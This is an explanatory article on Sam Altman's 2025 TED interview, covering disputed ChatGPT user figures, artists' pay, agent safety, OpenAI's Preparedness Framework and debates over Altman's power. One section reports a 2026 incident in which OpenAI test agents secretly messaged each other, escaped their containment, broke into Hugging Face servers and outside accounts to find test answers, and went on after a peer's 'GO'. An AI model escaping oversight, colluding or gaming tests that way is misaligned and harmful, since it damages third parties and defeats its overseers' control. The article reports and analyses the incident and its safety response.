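# Sam Altman's 2025 TED interview with Chris Anderson: AI agents, safety and power

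## The interview and the disputed figures for ChatGPT's growth

On 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage in Vancouver for 47 minutes. Anderson is the head of TED, a nonprofit that films short talks and puts them online for free. OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. The two men discussed artists' pay, the safety of AI systems that act by themselves, Altman's power, and whether anyone could slow the technology down. Anderson also let slip a private remark about ChatGPT's growth, and reporters turned it into figures that neither man had given.

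Anderson, born in 1957, trained as a journalist and made his money in computer magazines. His foundation acquired the TED conference in 2001, and he has run it since 2002, according to his biography on TED's website. Altman left Stanford at 19 to found the social networking service Loopt and later became president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, according to TED Radio Hour's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*.

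Their conversation closed a five-day conference. Corporate Event News' *Humanity Reimagined* (2025) reported that more than 1,600 people attended and that AI came up in nearly all of the 88 talks. Several earlier speakers had criticized companies like Altman's or warned about what they were building, among them the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the technology critic Tristan Harris. Anderson put objections from all three to Altman, who spent a good part of the interview replying to them.

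In spring 2025, OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (2025) called it the largest private funding round in the history of technology. The company's new image generator, part of the GPT-4o model, had set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. Altman said that sign-ups had reached a million in a single hour, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’* (2025) in Fortune. The day before the interview, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would draw on a user's whole conversation history. It had also released an early agent, Operator, which could use a web browser for tasks such as booking a restaurant. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and critics saw its planned change of corporate structure as a betrayal of its founding purpose.

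Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, though it has no agreed definition, a problem the two men discussed for several minutes. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. An AI agent, or "agentic AI", carries out a task by itself over many steps, for example by using a browser or someone's files, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Guardrails are the limits a company builds into a product to control what it will say or do. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; both men called this "open source". Iterative deployment is OpenAI's practice of releasing successive systems to the public and learning from their faults while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a written policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding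 what safeguards they need before release.

Anderson began with pictures he had made using OpenAI's tools, and the conversation moved to artists' rights, then to open models and the company's growth. He asked what OpenAI had in its laboratories, and Altman named AI for science and agents that write software. The middle of the interview was about safety: whether Altman had seen anything frightening, why safety staff had left, what counts as AGI, how to keep agents within bounds, and whether governments should license powerful models. Anderson then read out a question that one of OpenAI's models had written for him, about who had given Altman the moral authority for what he was doing. He followed it with Elon Musk's charge that Altman had been corrupted by the "ring of power", which in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* corrupts whoever holds it. They then talked about Altman's newborn son,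 whether AI companies could agree to slow down, and finally the world the boy would grow up in.

### Consent and pay for artists

One of Anderson's pictures was a cartoon of Charlie Brown, and he suggested that it looked like theft, since OpenAI presumably had no deal with the estate behind "Peanuts". The audience applauded, and Altman told them they could clap about that all they wanted. Anderson then brought up Cadwalladr, who had shown the same audience a talk that ChatGPT wrote in her style. She complained in *Speaking truth to tech gods* (Cadwalladr, 2025), which includes the text of her speech, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on her work and personal data without her consent. Altman answered that the image generator refused requests for the style of a living artist but allowed the style of a studio or a movement. That rule allows the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki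 is alive and working, so it protects an artist's name better than the art. Anderson proposed that anyone whose name appears in a prompt should get a share of the revenue. Altman replied with the example of a musician who can't say how much of a new song came from one heard at age 11. That is a fair point about influence in general, but Anderson replied that he had asked about cases where the user types the name, which are easier. Altman then allowed that it "would be cool" to find a model in which artists opt in and get paid.

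VentureBeat ran Altman's comments about paying artists under a heading that said OpenAI planned to do so, but the transcript contains no such plan. The Decoder's *Paying artists for AI art would be 'cool'* more accurately reported no firm commitment. It added that OpenAI had still not released Media Manager, an opt-out tool for training data that it had announced in May 2024. An opt-in scheme for named styles would not address Cadwalladr's objection, which was to the training.

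### What had doubled?

The discussion of ChatGPT's growth began when Anderson asked whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose open model had reportedly cost far less than OpenAI's, undermined the case for spending tens of billions of dollars. Altman said that he spent all day begging people for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that DeepSeek's launch had not seemed to affect ChatGPT's growth. Anderson then asked about a "shocking number" he had heard from Altman backstage, but Altman talked about his exhausted teams and gave no number. When Anderson asked how many users ChatGPT had, Altman said the last published figure was 500 million weekly active users and that it was growing very rapidly.

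Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics* has the cleanest transcript of what followed. Anderson said Altman had told him that something "doubled in just a few weeks", then wondered aloud what it was: "Like in terms of compute or in terms of ..." Altman interrupted to say he had said that privately. Anderson apologised, said he had misremembered, and offered to edit it out, but TED left it in. Altman added only that "it" was growing very fast.

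Altman gave the third figure several minutes later, when Anderson asked why members of the safety team had left. Defending OpenAI's safety record, Altman said that something like 10 percent of the world now used its systems "a lot".

Altman did not say in any of this that ChatGPT's users had doubled or that it had 800 million of them. Both claims appeared in the press within days. Investing.com's *Sam Altman faces scrutiny at TED amid surging user growth* (2025) stated that the user base had doubled and moved the 10 percent remark next to the disclosure, where it reads like a confirmation. Nolan also took the doubling to refer to users, but explicitly converted 10 percent of the world into about 800 million people. VentureBeat simply reported that Altman had revealed 800 million weekly active users.

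VentureBeat gave no source for its figure of 800 million, but it is fairly safe to infer that it took 10 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people. OpenAI had announced 400 million weekly users in February, and doubling that also gives 800 million, which may have made the figure look better supported than it was. Altman's remark was too loose to support the calculation. "A lot" need not mean weekly, "our systems" includes more than ChatGPT, and "something like 10 percent" was a rough estimate made while arguing about something else. Altman's own figure of 500 million is 6.25 percent of the world's population. VentureBeat was careless with his words elsewhere, too. It has him saying that OpenAI's GPUs were "melting", which is not in the transcript, and it includes a remark of Anderson's in one of Altman's answers.

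If users had not doubled, computing use is the obvious candidate. It is the only possibility Anderson named, and Altman had been talking about his shortage of chips a minute earlier. Generating images takes a lot of computation, so a surge in its popularity could double the load on OpenAI's machines while the number of users rose much less. But Anderson was asking a question and broke off before giving the alternative, and Altman never said which it was. This doubt is missing from some transcripts. In The Singju Post's version (2025), for example, Anderson states that OpenAI had doubled "in terms of computer", with no second option.

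The reported user counts make it hard to believe that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled within a few weeks. Nolan gives 300 million in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. A doubling to the 500 million Altman cited would have had to start from about 250 million in March, well below what OpenAI had already announced. If the count had instead doubled from 400 million to 800 million by the day of the interview, ChatGPT would have had to lose 100 million weekly users over the summer, because OpenAI reported 700 million in August 2025, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. OpenAI did not report 800 million until October, as Ammon News noted when the count hit 900 million in February 2026. VentureBeat had put the count at 800 million six months before OpenAI did.

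OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The announcement did not specify weekly users, but OpenAI's later post on advertising, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, gives the figure as more than a billion weekly. The 500 million cited at TED had therefore doubled in nearly sixteen months. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The latest figure is about 1.2 billion weekly users, which OpenAI first gave in September 2026. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that more than 100 million subscribers were paying.

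These numbers are not exact counts of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) drew attention to a footnote on the counting method in a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. The company counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone who has two accounts, or who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop without logging in, can be counted twice. It is unclear when OpenAI began including visitors who don't log in, so the early and late figures may not measure the same thing. At face value, 1.2 billion is about 15 percent of the world's population, and the share passed Altman's 10 percent in the autumn of 2025. The actual share of people is lower, but nobody outside the company can reliably estimate by how much.

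### Reception

Most of the coverage focused on the mood. Nolan described the conversation as pointed and occasionally tense, and Investing.com used nearly the same words. VentureBeat called it the most uncomfortable and most important AI interview of the year, and said concrete answers on safeguards were scarce. Corporate Event News called it perhaps the most talked-about session of the conference. In the blog post *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, one viewer found Altman guarded and often annoyed, and noticed that he answered a question about his core values by talking about OpenAI's goals. The viewer still thought the interview was worth watching.

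The harshest response was to Altman's retort about clapping. In *Sam Altman’s attitude problem*, Gary Marcus contrasted it with Altman's statement to the US Senate in May 2023 that creators deserve control over how others use their work. The contrast is real, though Marcus was not neutral, and his post opens by saying that Altman is not a nice fellow. Altman's remarks right after the retort were milder than the clip suggests. He went on to say that creative work probably needed a new economic model, and later expressed sympathy for people who wished the change weren't happening.

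The audience clapped at the accusation of theft, but also when Altman said he would rather learn what hundreds of millions of users want than leave the decisions to small elite summits. Anderson was a less hostile interviewer than one would expect from the headlines. He pressed the same point two or three times on artists and on safety, but he took back his disclosure about growth as soon as Altman objected, and he ended by telling Altman that everyone in the room would be cheering him on to do the right thing. Altman was the touchier of the two. Halfway through, he said he could tell Anderson was "not a big AI fan", and Anderson answered that he used AI every day.

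TED's description of the video, *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025), calls the conversation "probing" and does not mention the friction. TED Radio Hour later reused the interview in an episode on who is really shaping the future of AI.

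## What Altman expected of AI agents and how he said they would be made safe

Altman expected ChatGPT to turn from a tool that answers questions into a companion that knows its user. It would learn about a person over a lifetime, he said, perhaps by listening throughout the day, and would become an "extension of yourself". Anderson had tried the new memory feature by asking ChatGPT what it knew about him, and the answer left him excited and "a little bit queasy". He brought up the film *Her*, in which an AI reads a man's emails, decides he is a great writer and persuades a publisher to take him on. Altman doubted it would happen exactly like that, but he thought AI would soon offer people help they hadn't asked for.

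Altman said that writing software had already changed a great deal in two years, and he expected another change of that size "in the coming months", once agents began doing the engineering. He was most excited about AI for science, because he regards new discoveries as the main thing that makes people's lives better. He expected progress against disease first and thought physics might take a little longer. He said only that he didn't think the laws of physics ruled out room-temperature superconductors.

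Anderson's last question was about the world Altman's son would grow up in. Altman recalled a video of a toddler in a waiting room who swiped at a magazine and got angry, thinking it was a broken iPad. He hoped his own children would never be smarter than AI. They would have "incredible material abundance" and would look back on the people in the room with pity. He didn't explain how the abundance would reach everyone, and Anderson had run out of time to ask.

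### Why ChatGPT was not yet AGI

Anderson said that ChatGPT already felt like a general intelligence because it could answer intelligently about anything he asked. Altman replied that it was still "embarrassingly bad" at many things, and that fixing those would not be enough, because ChatGPT did not keep learning. It couldn't work on its own weaknesses, or discover new science and update its understanding. He then suggested a lower bar, under which a system might count as AGI if it could do any knowledge work a person does at a computer, even if it couldn't improve itself. ChatGPT couldn't do that either, since nobody could give it a task from their job and have it search the web, phone someone, look through the files and finish.

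When Anderson asked whether OpenAI had its own clear definition of AGI, Altman joked that ten of its researchers would give fourteen definitions. Anderson found this worrying in a company whose mission was to reach AGI safely. Altman answered that the models would keep improving, that different people would call them AGI at different points, and that they would then go far beyond all of those points. He said the important thing was to keep them safe throughout.

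This is a sound argument about safety, because if dangerous abilities arrive one at a time, a company that waits for "AGI" before taking precautions will act too late for some of them. But Anderson had asked about OpenAI's mission, which the company still describes as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has met that goal when its own researchers can't agree on what AGI is.

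### Operator, Bengio and the credit card

Altman's lower bar for AGI nearly describes a very good AI agent, and Anderson turned to agents next. Anderson had asked Operator to book a restaurant, but he stopped when it requested his credit card. He linked his unease to Yoshua Bengio's talk at the conference three days earlier, which is transcribed in The Singju Post's *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. In Anderson's summary, Bengio had warned people to watch agents in particular, because everything could go wrong once people gave AI the power to act on the internet. The "safer path" in the talk's title was AI that helps people understand the world without acting in it on its own.

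Altman first said that Anderson could phone the restaurant instead of using an agent. Anderson replied that someone else might tell an agent to rewrite the internet. Altman didn't respond to that point, but recalled refusing to type his card number into a website because his parents had convinced him that someone would read it. Then companies built anti-fraud systems and people got comfortable, and he expected the same slow process with agents.

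The comparison with online payments covers only part of the problem. People who distrusted online payments could avoid them, and those who used them mostly risked their own money, but nobody can opt out of being affected by a stranger's agent. The danger with cards also came from thieves, whereas an agent can do damage even when everyone involved means well. Altman later conceded that AI systems would be "clicking around the internet" whether or not everyone was comfortable with it, and called this the "most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced".

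### "A good product is a safe product"

Altman's main reason for optimism was commercial. He argued that people will not use an agent if they think it might empty their bank account or delete their data, so OpenAI can't sell agents without making them trustworthy. For this reason, he said, safety and capability are becoming the same thing.

This argument works for the harms he named. An emptied bank account hurts the customer, who notices at once and knows whom to blame. The argument works much less well for the companion he had described earlier, which could flatter or steer its user for years without the user minding. It also doesn't cover harm to people who aren't customers. The person who sent an agent may be satisfied even if it harms a third party, and a user who wants that harm would consider an agent that refuses a worse product.

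Anderson next imagined a case of this kind, in which someone told an agent to spread the message that some group of people was evil, and the agent decided that it had to copy itself everywhere to do so. Here Altman pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he said existed for such cases, rather than to users' trust.

### Track record and testing time

Altman had earlier answered the question about departed safety staff by pointing to OpenAI's record. Anderson objected that the record was not really the issue when people feared a power growing exponentially, and that what mattered was OpenAI's ability to shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. "No, it kind of is," Altman said, meaning that the record did matter. Coconote has the line, while The Singju Post runs a garbled version of it into Anderson's sentence.

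Altman agreed that being able to shut things down was important. But he argued for iterative deployment because people can't wait until a model turns out to be very smart to start caring about safety.

A good record is some evidence of a company's habits, such as whether it tests its products and admits faults, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a system with new abilities. If agents were the hardest safety problem so far, as Altman said, OpenAI had earned its record on easier ones. Iterative deployment has a similar limit, because it depends on faults appearing in a mild form before a severe one, and on the company having time between releases to understand what it has learned.

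On the day of the interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper also reported that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 but might get less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. One person familiar with the GPT-4 testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A person who knew about o3's testing called the haste "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

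OpenAI replied that automating some of the tests had made them faster, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. That is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist, but automation helps less with abilities nobody thought to look for, which testers tend to find by spending time with a model. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the public could not check either side's account. Anderson didn't mention the newspaper's report. Later in the conversation, Altman cited the absence of serious problems as evidence that OpenAI was not rushing things out.

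### The Preparedness Framework, four days later

Altman told Anderson that OpenAI would update the framework over time. The company published a new version on 15 April, four days after the interview. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company commits to testing whether its models can help make biological or chemical weapons, hack, or speed up AI research, since these abilities could lead to such harm.

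Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it would create a new kind of danger, for example by being able to break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, and must halt development until it has specified what they are. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

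Neither persuasion nor self-replication, the two halves of Anderson's example, fits the three tracked categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved self-replication to a list of "research categories", for which it had not yet worked out how the harm would come about or how to measure the ability. The same list includes "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. The policy Altman cited was therefore largely a plan for further research on the subject he had called the most consequential. The research categories figured in one firm rule, which required a report on safeguards against a model's own misbehavior if the model showed long-range autonomy and had also reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

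*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that experts were divided over the update. Some praised the clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but criticized the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a special purpose. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected to removing persuasion from the framework because she thought it could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children. Her concern is quite relevant to a companion that has known its user for life. An anonymous safety researcher defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release.

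In the most disputed passage, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions that make the clause less alarming. The company would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate" on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. It also criticized OpenAI for not saying how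 sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked.

### What agents could do by 2026

Altman's expectations about what agents would be able to do held up well. In April 2025, Operator could only just book a table. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI routinely used coding agents in its own work and monitored most of their use automatically. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent 898 tasks that each require breaking into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. By July, OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers to 700 of them.

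On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the company's new model, Astra, as the first to reach the Critical level for hacking. Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called that "very AGI-like". In the Vancouver interview, he had said that ChatGPT lacked several abilities, including discovering new science.

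### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no user had asked them to. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the test's solutions. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they had also entered four accounts on other services.

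OpenAI's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks that came up in the messages, 93 percent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they carried on because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answers. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

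Anderson had asked whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected itself. OpenAI had earlier warning signs. One of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 5 July the security team opened an incident over damage to an internal system. It closed off some of the agents' access and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board.

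No part of Altman's safety case had prepared OpenAI for this. The need to keep customers' trust had led the company to build good protections for them. OpenAI later found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but it had not used those protections in its own tests. Iterative deployment could not expose the faults of a model that nobody planned to deploy. The Preparedness Framework tied most of its safeguards to release and reserved its strictest rules on development for models at the Critical level, where OpenAI had not yet placed any. Its 2025 text did warn, however, that a model able to act for long periods and get past its containment could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

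In Altman's favor, the damage was limited, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and changed its practice. This fits the approach he had described on stage, of learning from small failures before large ones happen. But he had been talking about products that people choose to use, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

The changes delayed OpenAI's training. The company stopped one form of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth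 as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It announced this on 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might already have reached the Critical level. In 2025 it had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It added that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had since found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists containing models during research, well before any customer sees them, as the first safeguard.

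OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. The day before, Altman told Axios that things had "all gone quite well so far" and that people should not read too much into the one incident. In Vancouver, he had said that OpenAI could develop agents only as fast as it could make them trustworthy to users. He now expected the company's overall progress to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

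## The ring of power and the question of moral authority

After half an hour on whether OpenAI's technology was safe, Anderson read Altman a question generated by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold for $200 a month. Anderson had asked it for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman, and it took two minutes to respond. The question was who had given Altman, or anyone, the moral authority to create technology that could reshape the destiny of the whole human species, and how he was personally accountable if he was wrong.

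Altman said that Anderson had been asking him versions of this question all along, and added, "What do you think?" The audience laughed and clapped. Anderson began to offer his own version of it, but Altman said, "But no answer?" and asked how he would answer it. Anderson said he didn't know. The Singju Post attributes "But no answer?" to Anderson, but Coconote attributes it to Altman, which fits what follows.

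Anderson then described two stories people told about Altman. In one, he was a visionary who had beaten Google with far fewer people. In the other, he had abandoned OpenAI's openness for the allure of building something very powerful, had lost key colleagues and could not be trusted. Anderson asked what core values could assure the world that someone with so much power was entitled to it.

This question was easier because good values may make a man safer to trust with power, but they don't show that anyone gave it to him or settle what happens if he is wrong. In two sentences about himself, Altman said he was a "nuanced character" and that some of the praise and some of the criticism was probably true. The rest of his answer was about OpenAI. He said its tactics had changed because it hadn't expected to need a company or so much capital, but its adherence to its mission was very strong. He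 also said it had put capable and safe AI in the hands of a great many people, and that it would be hard to give it a bad grade for that. On accountability, he said only that OpenAI had made mistakes and would make more.

Altman could have answered more plainly that nobody grants this authority, because a company doesn't need permission to train a model, and that afterwards the company answers to the courts, its customers and its board. That would have been true, and a reasonable start to an argument about whether it is enough.

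### The promise of open models

Altman conceded one criticism, that OpenAI should release more open models. Earlier in the interview he had promised a "very powerful" one, near the frontier and better than any open model then available. He said OpenAI had held its first community session about it the night before. He joked that if Anderson invited him back in a year, it would be to yell at him because somebody had misused the model.

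OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Altman had said the company waited so long out of caution, because it had been unsure what its systems would do in the world. An email that came out in Musk's lawsuit, posted in July 2026 by the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison, shows that Altman also saw open models as a way to hinder competitors. In October 2022 he told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the rival company Stability did, partly because this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email doesn't disprove the caution, which concerned stronger models, but it makes it harder to treat openness as the unselfish choice.

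### Musk's charge and Altman's challenge

Anderson showed a picture of Tolkien's ring and said that Elon Musk thought it had corrupted Altman, adding that one could say the same of Musk. The remark dates from 29 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and taken him back. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks OpenAI may have made a dangerous discovery* (2023), Musk told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the DealBook Summit that he had "mixed feelings about Sam" and that "the ring of power can corrupt." Musk was warning that power can corrupt, but Anderson presented the remark as a judgment that it had already corrupted Altman. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Musk also wanted the public to know why the board had acted, and noted that he was building a rival company, xAI.

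Anderson asked whether Altman ever felt the ring of power. Altman replied by asking how he was doing compared with other chief executives who had gained a lot of power, and the audience applauded. Anderson said that Altman wasn't a rude, angry person and that his personal conduct was impressive. Altman then asked Anderson to name something Altman had done that showed that power had corrupted him.

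Anderson raised OpenAI's move to a for-profit model, but he attributed the criticism to "some people" and withdrew most of it himself. He said the change would make Altman "fabulously wealthy", but he didn't believe money was the motive. He thought Altman wanted to build things that were "insanely cool", and worried that competition made it impossible to go at the right pace. He then asked what having such power felt like, so Altman never had to defend the for-profit change.

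"Shockingly, the same as before," Altman said. He thought people could get used to anything step by step. He may well be sincere, but his answer is weak evidence that power hasn't changed him, because someone who adjusts to power gradually would find it hard to notice its effects on him. Five months later he gave the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a darker account, which Roytburg (2025) reported in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*.

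Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and regards the technology as a threat to human survival, thought it telling that other coverage had avoided the ring exchange "essentially entirely". That overstates it, since VentureBeat had a subheading about the ring and quoted the reply about feeling the same. But VentureBeat left out the challenge, which was the most revealing part, and presented Altman's earlier answer about core values as his defense against Musk's charge.

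### The button

Anderson then turned to Altman's newborn son. He asked whether Altman would press a red button that would probably give the boy the most unbelievable life but had a 10 percent chance of destroying him.

"In the literal case, no," Altman said, adding that he didn't feel he was doing this with his work either. He said fatherhood had made it extremely hard to spend time away from his son, but he had already cared about not destroying the world and "didn't need a kid for that part".

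Altman described a feeling, but the denial needs an argument. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if OpenAI carries on and *q* the chance if it stops. The button represents the danger OpenAI is responsible for, which is *p* − *q*. One could deny the resemblance by showing either that *p* is far below 10 percent or that *q* is nearly as high as *p*, so that stopping would hardly help. If the world faces a 10 percent risk without OpenAI and 11 percent with it, OpenAI's button carries a 1 percent risk.

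Altman didn't argue that the risk was low, and given his past statements, he couldn't simply assume it. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Neither statement gives a number, but both suggest that he didn't consider the risk negligible.

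Altman had supplied a premise for the second defense earlier in the interview, when he said that advanced AI was going to happen in any case, but he didn't connect it to the button. The premise wouldn't have been enough on its own, since OpenAI could still raise the danger by making its rivals hurry. The reasoning dates from OpenAI's founding. Altman persuaded Musk to help fund the company by arguing that Google should not be the one to build advanced AI, according to a New Yorker investigation discussed in *OpenAI #16*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

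The comparison is partly unfair to Altman. His son would have an ordinary life if he left the button alone, whereas a world that stops developing AI may go without cures it could have had. Altman had mentioned progress against disease earlier and could have raised it here. But the comparison is also too easy on him, because the button endangers only his own child. Mowshowitz admired the question and said he would love those odds, since he thinks the real ones are worse.

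### Eight answers to Altman's challenge

Mowshowitz also gave eight examples in response to Altman's request, which Anderson had not answered. The examples vary considerably in quality.

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is the most serious case. He had long said it was important that the board could fire him. When it did, he was back within days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. Mowshowitz concluded that the board cannot fire Altman but Altman can fire the board. Altman's part in these events is disputed, though the events themselves are not. He says he was ready to accept the decision until others fought it. The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that he went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

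Mowshowitz's next example was that Altman had purged OpenAI of his enemies, and that most of its senior people who feared for human survival had left. "Purged" is Mowshowitz's judgment, since they resigned, but one of them, Jan Leike, gave reasons that support the complaint. Leike had helped lead the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. He cited basic disagreements with the leadership and trouble getting computing power, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. At TED, Altman attributed the departures to "different views about AI safety systems".

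In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged the same team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and a year later it dissolved the team. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it had received between 1 and 2 percent. OpenAI disputes a related claim, that it kept the better chips for work that made money. One of its alignment researchers has since said that alignment is among the company's largest and best-equipped research programs. Mowshowitz added that Altman now talks as if existential risks did not exist. The TED interview is evidence against that, because Altman listed bioterror, cyberattacks and self-improving models that escape control as big risks.

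Two more items were that Altman had turned against the regulation he once asked for and that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety. The safety claim relied partly on that week's anonymous accounts of shortened testing, which OpenAI contested. The weakest item was Altman's habit of saying that AGI would arrive without changing people's lives much. Mowshowitz called this absurd, and he may be right, but a bad forecast is poor evidence of corruption. Altman has since moved away from that forecast, and by April 2026 he was writing about perhaps the largest change to society ever.

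One reader thought the list had missed the most telling case. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and could withhold equity they had already earned if they refused. The reader argued that threatening colleagues reveals more about character than outmaneuvering Musk or a board, which is ordinary corporate politics. Altman said in 2024 that he hadn't known about the equity clause and was embarrassed by it.

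### The nonprofit

The two remaining items concern OpenAI's move to become a for-profit, the one example Anderson gave. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had gone from a nonprofit to a hybrid and was trying to become an ordinary company, and that Altman, who used to say he had no equity, would get a lot of it. He also said the change amounted to "outright theft" of the nonprofit's assets, arguably the second-biggest theft in history.

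OpenAI's hybrid was a "capped-profit" company that belonged to the nonprofit and limited how much investors could earn. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized it as a for-profit company without the caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker passages in thezvi. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives a valuation of $852 billion, which would make a stake of that size worth about $220 billion. OpenAI therefore has some reason to call the foundation one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. But the stake could still be worth less than what the foundation gave up, which was the profit above the caps and sole control of the company, and calling the reorganization "theft" assumes that it is.

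AP also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed a stake worth about $30 billion. Anderson's phrase "fabulously wealthy" was therefore accurate for at least one founder, though Brockman's stake doesn't indicate what Altman holds, if anything.

In the week of the TED interview, a group of former OpenAI employees who were not parties to Musk's lawsuit filed a brief supporting his side. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher who had criticized the updated Preparedness Framework, discussed the brief in The Cognitive Revolution episode *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The brief deserves more weight than Musk's own complaint because the former employees were not running a competitor. According to the New Yorker, Altman had told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took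 large pay cuts to work there.

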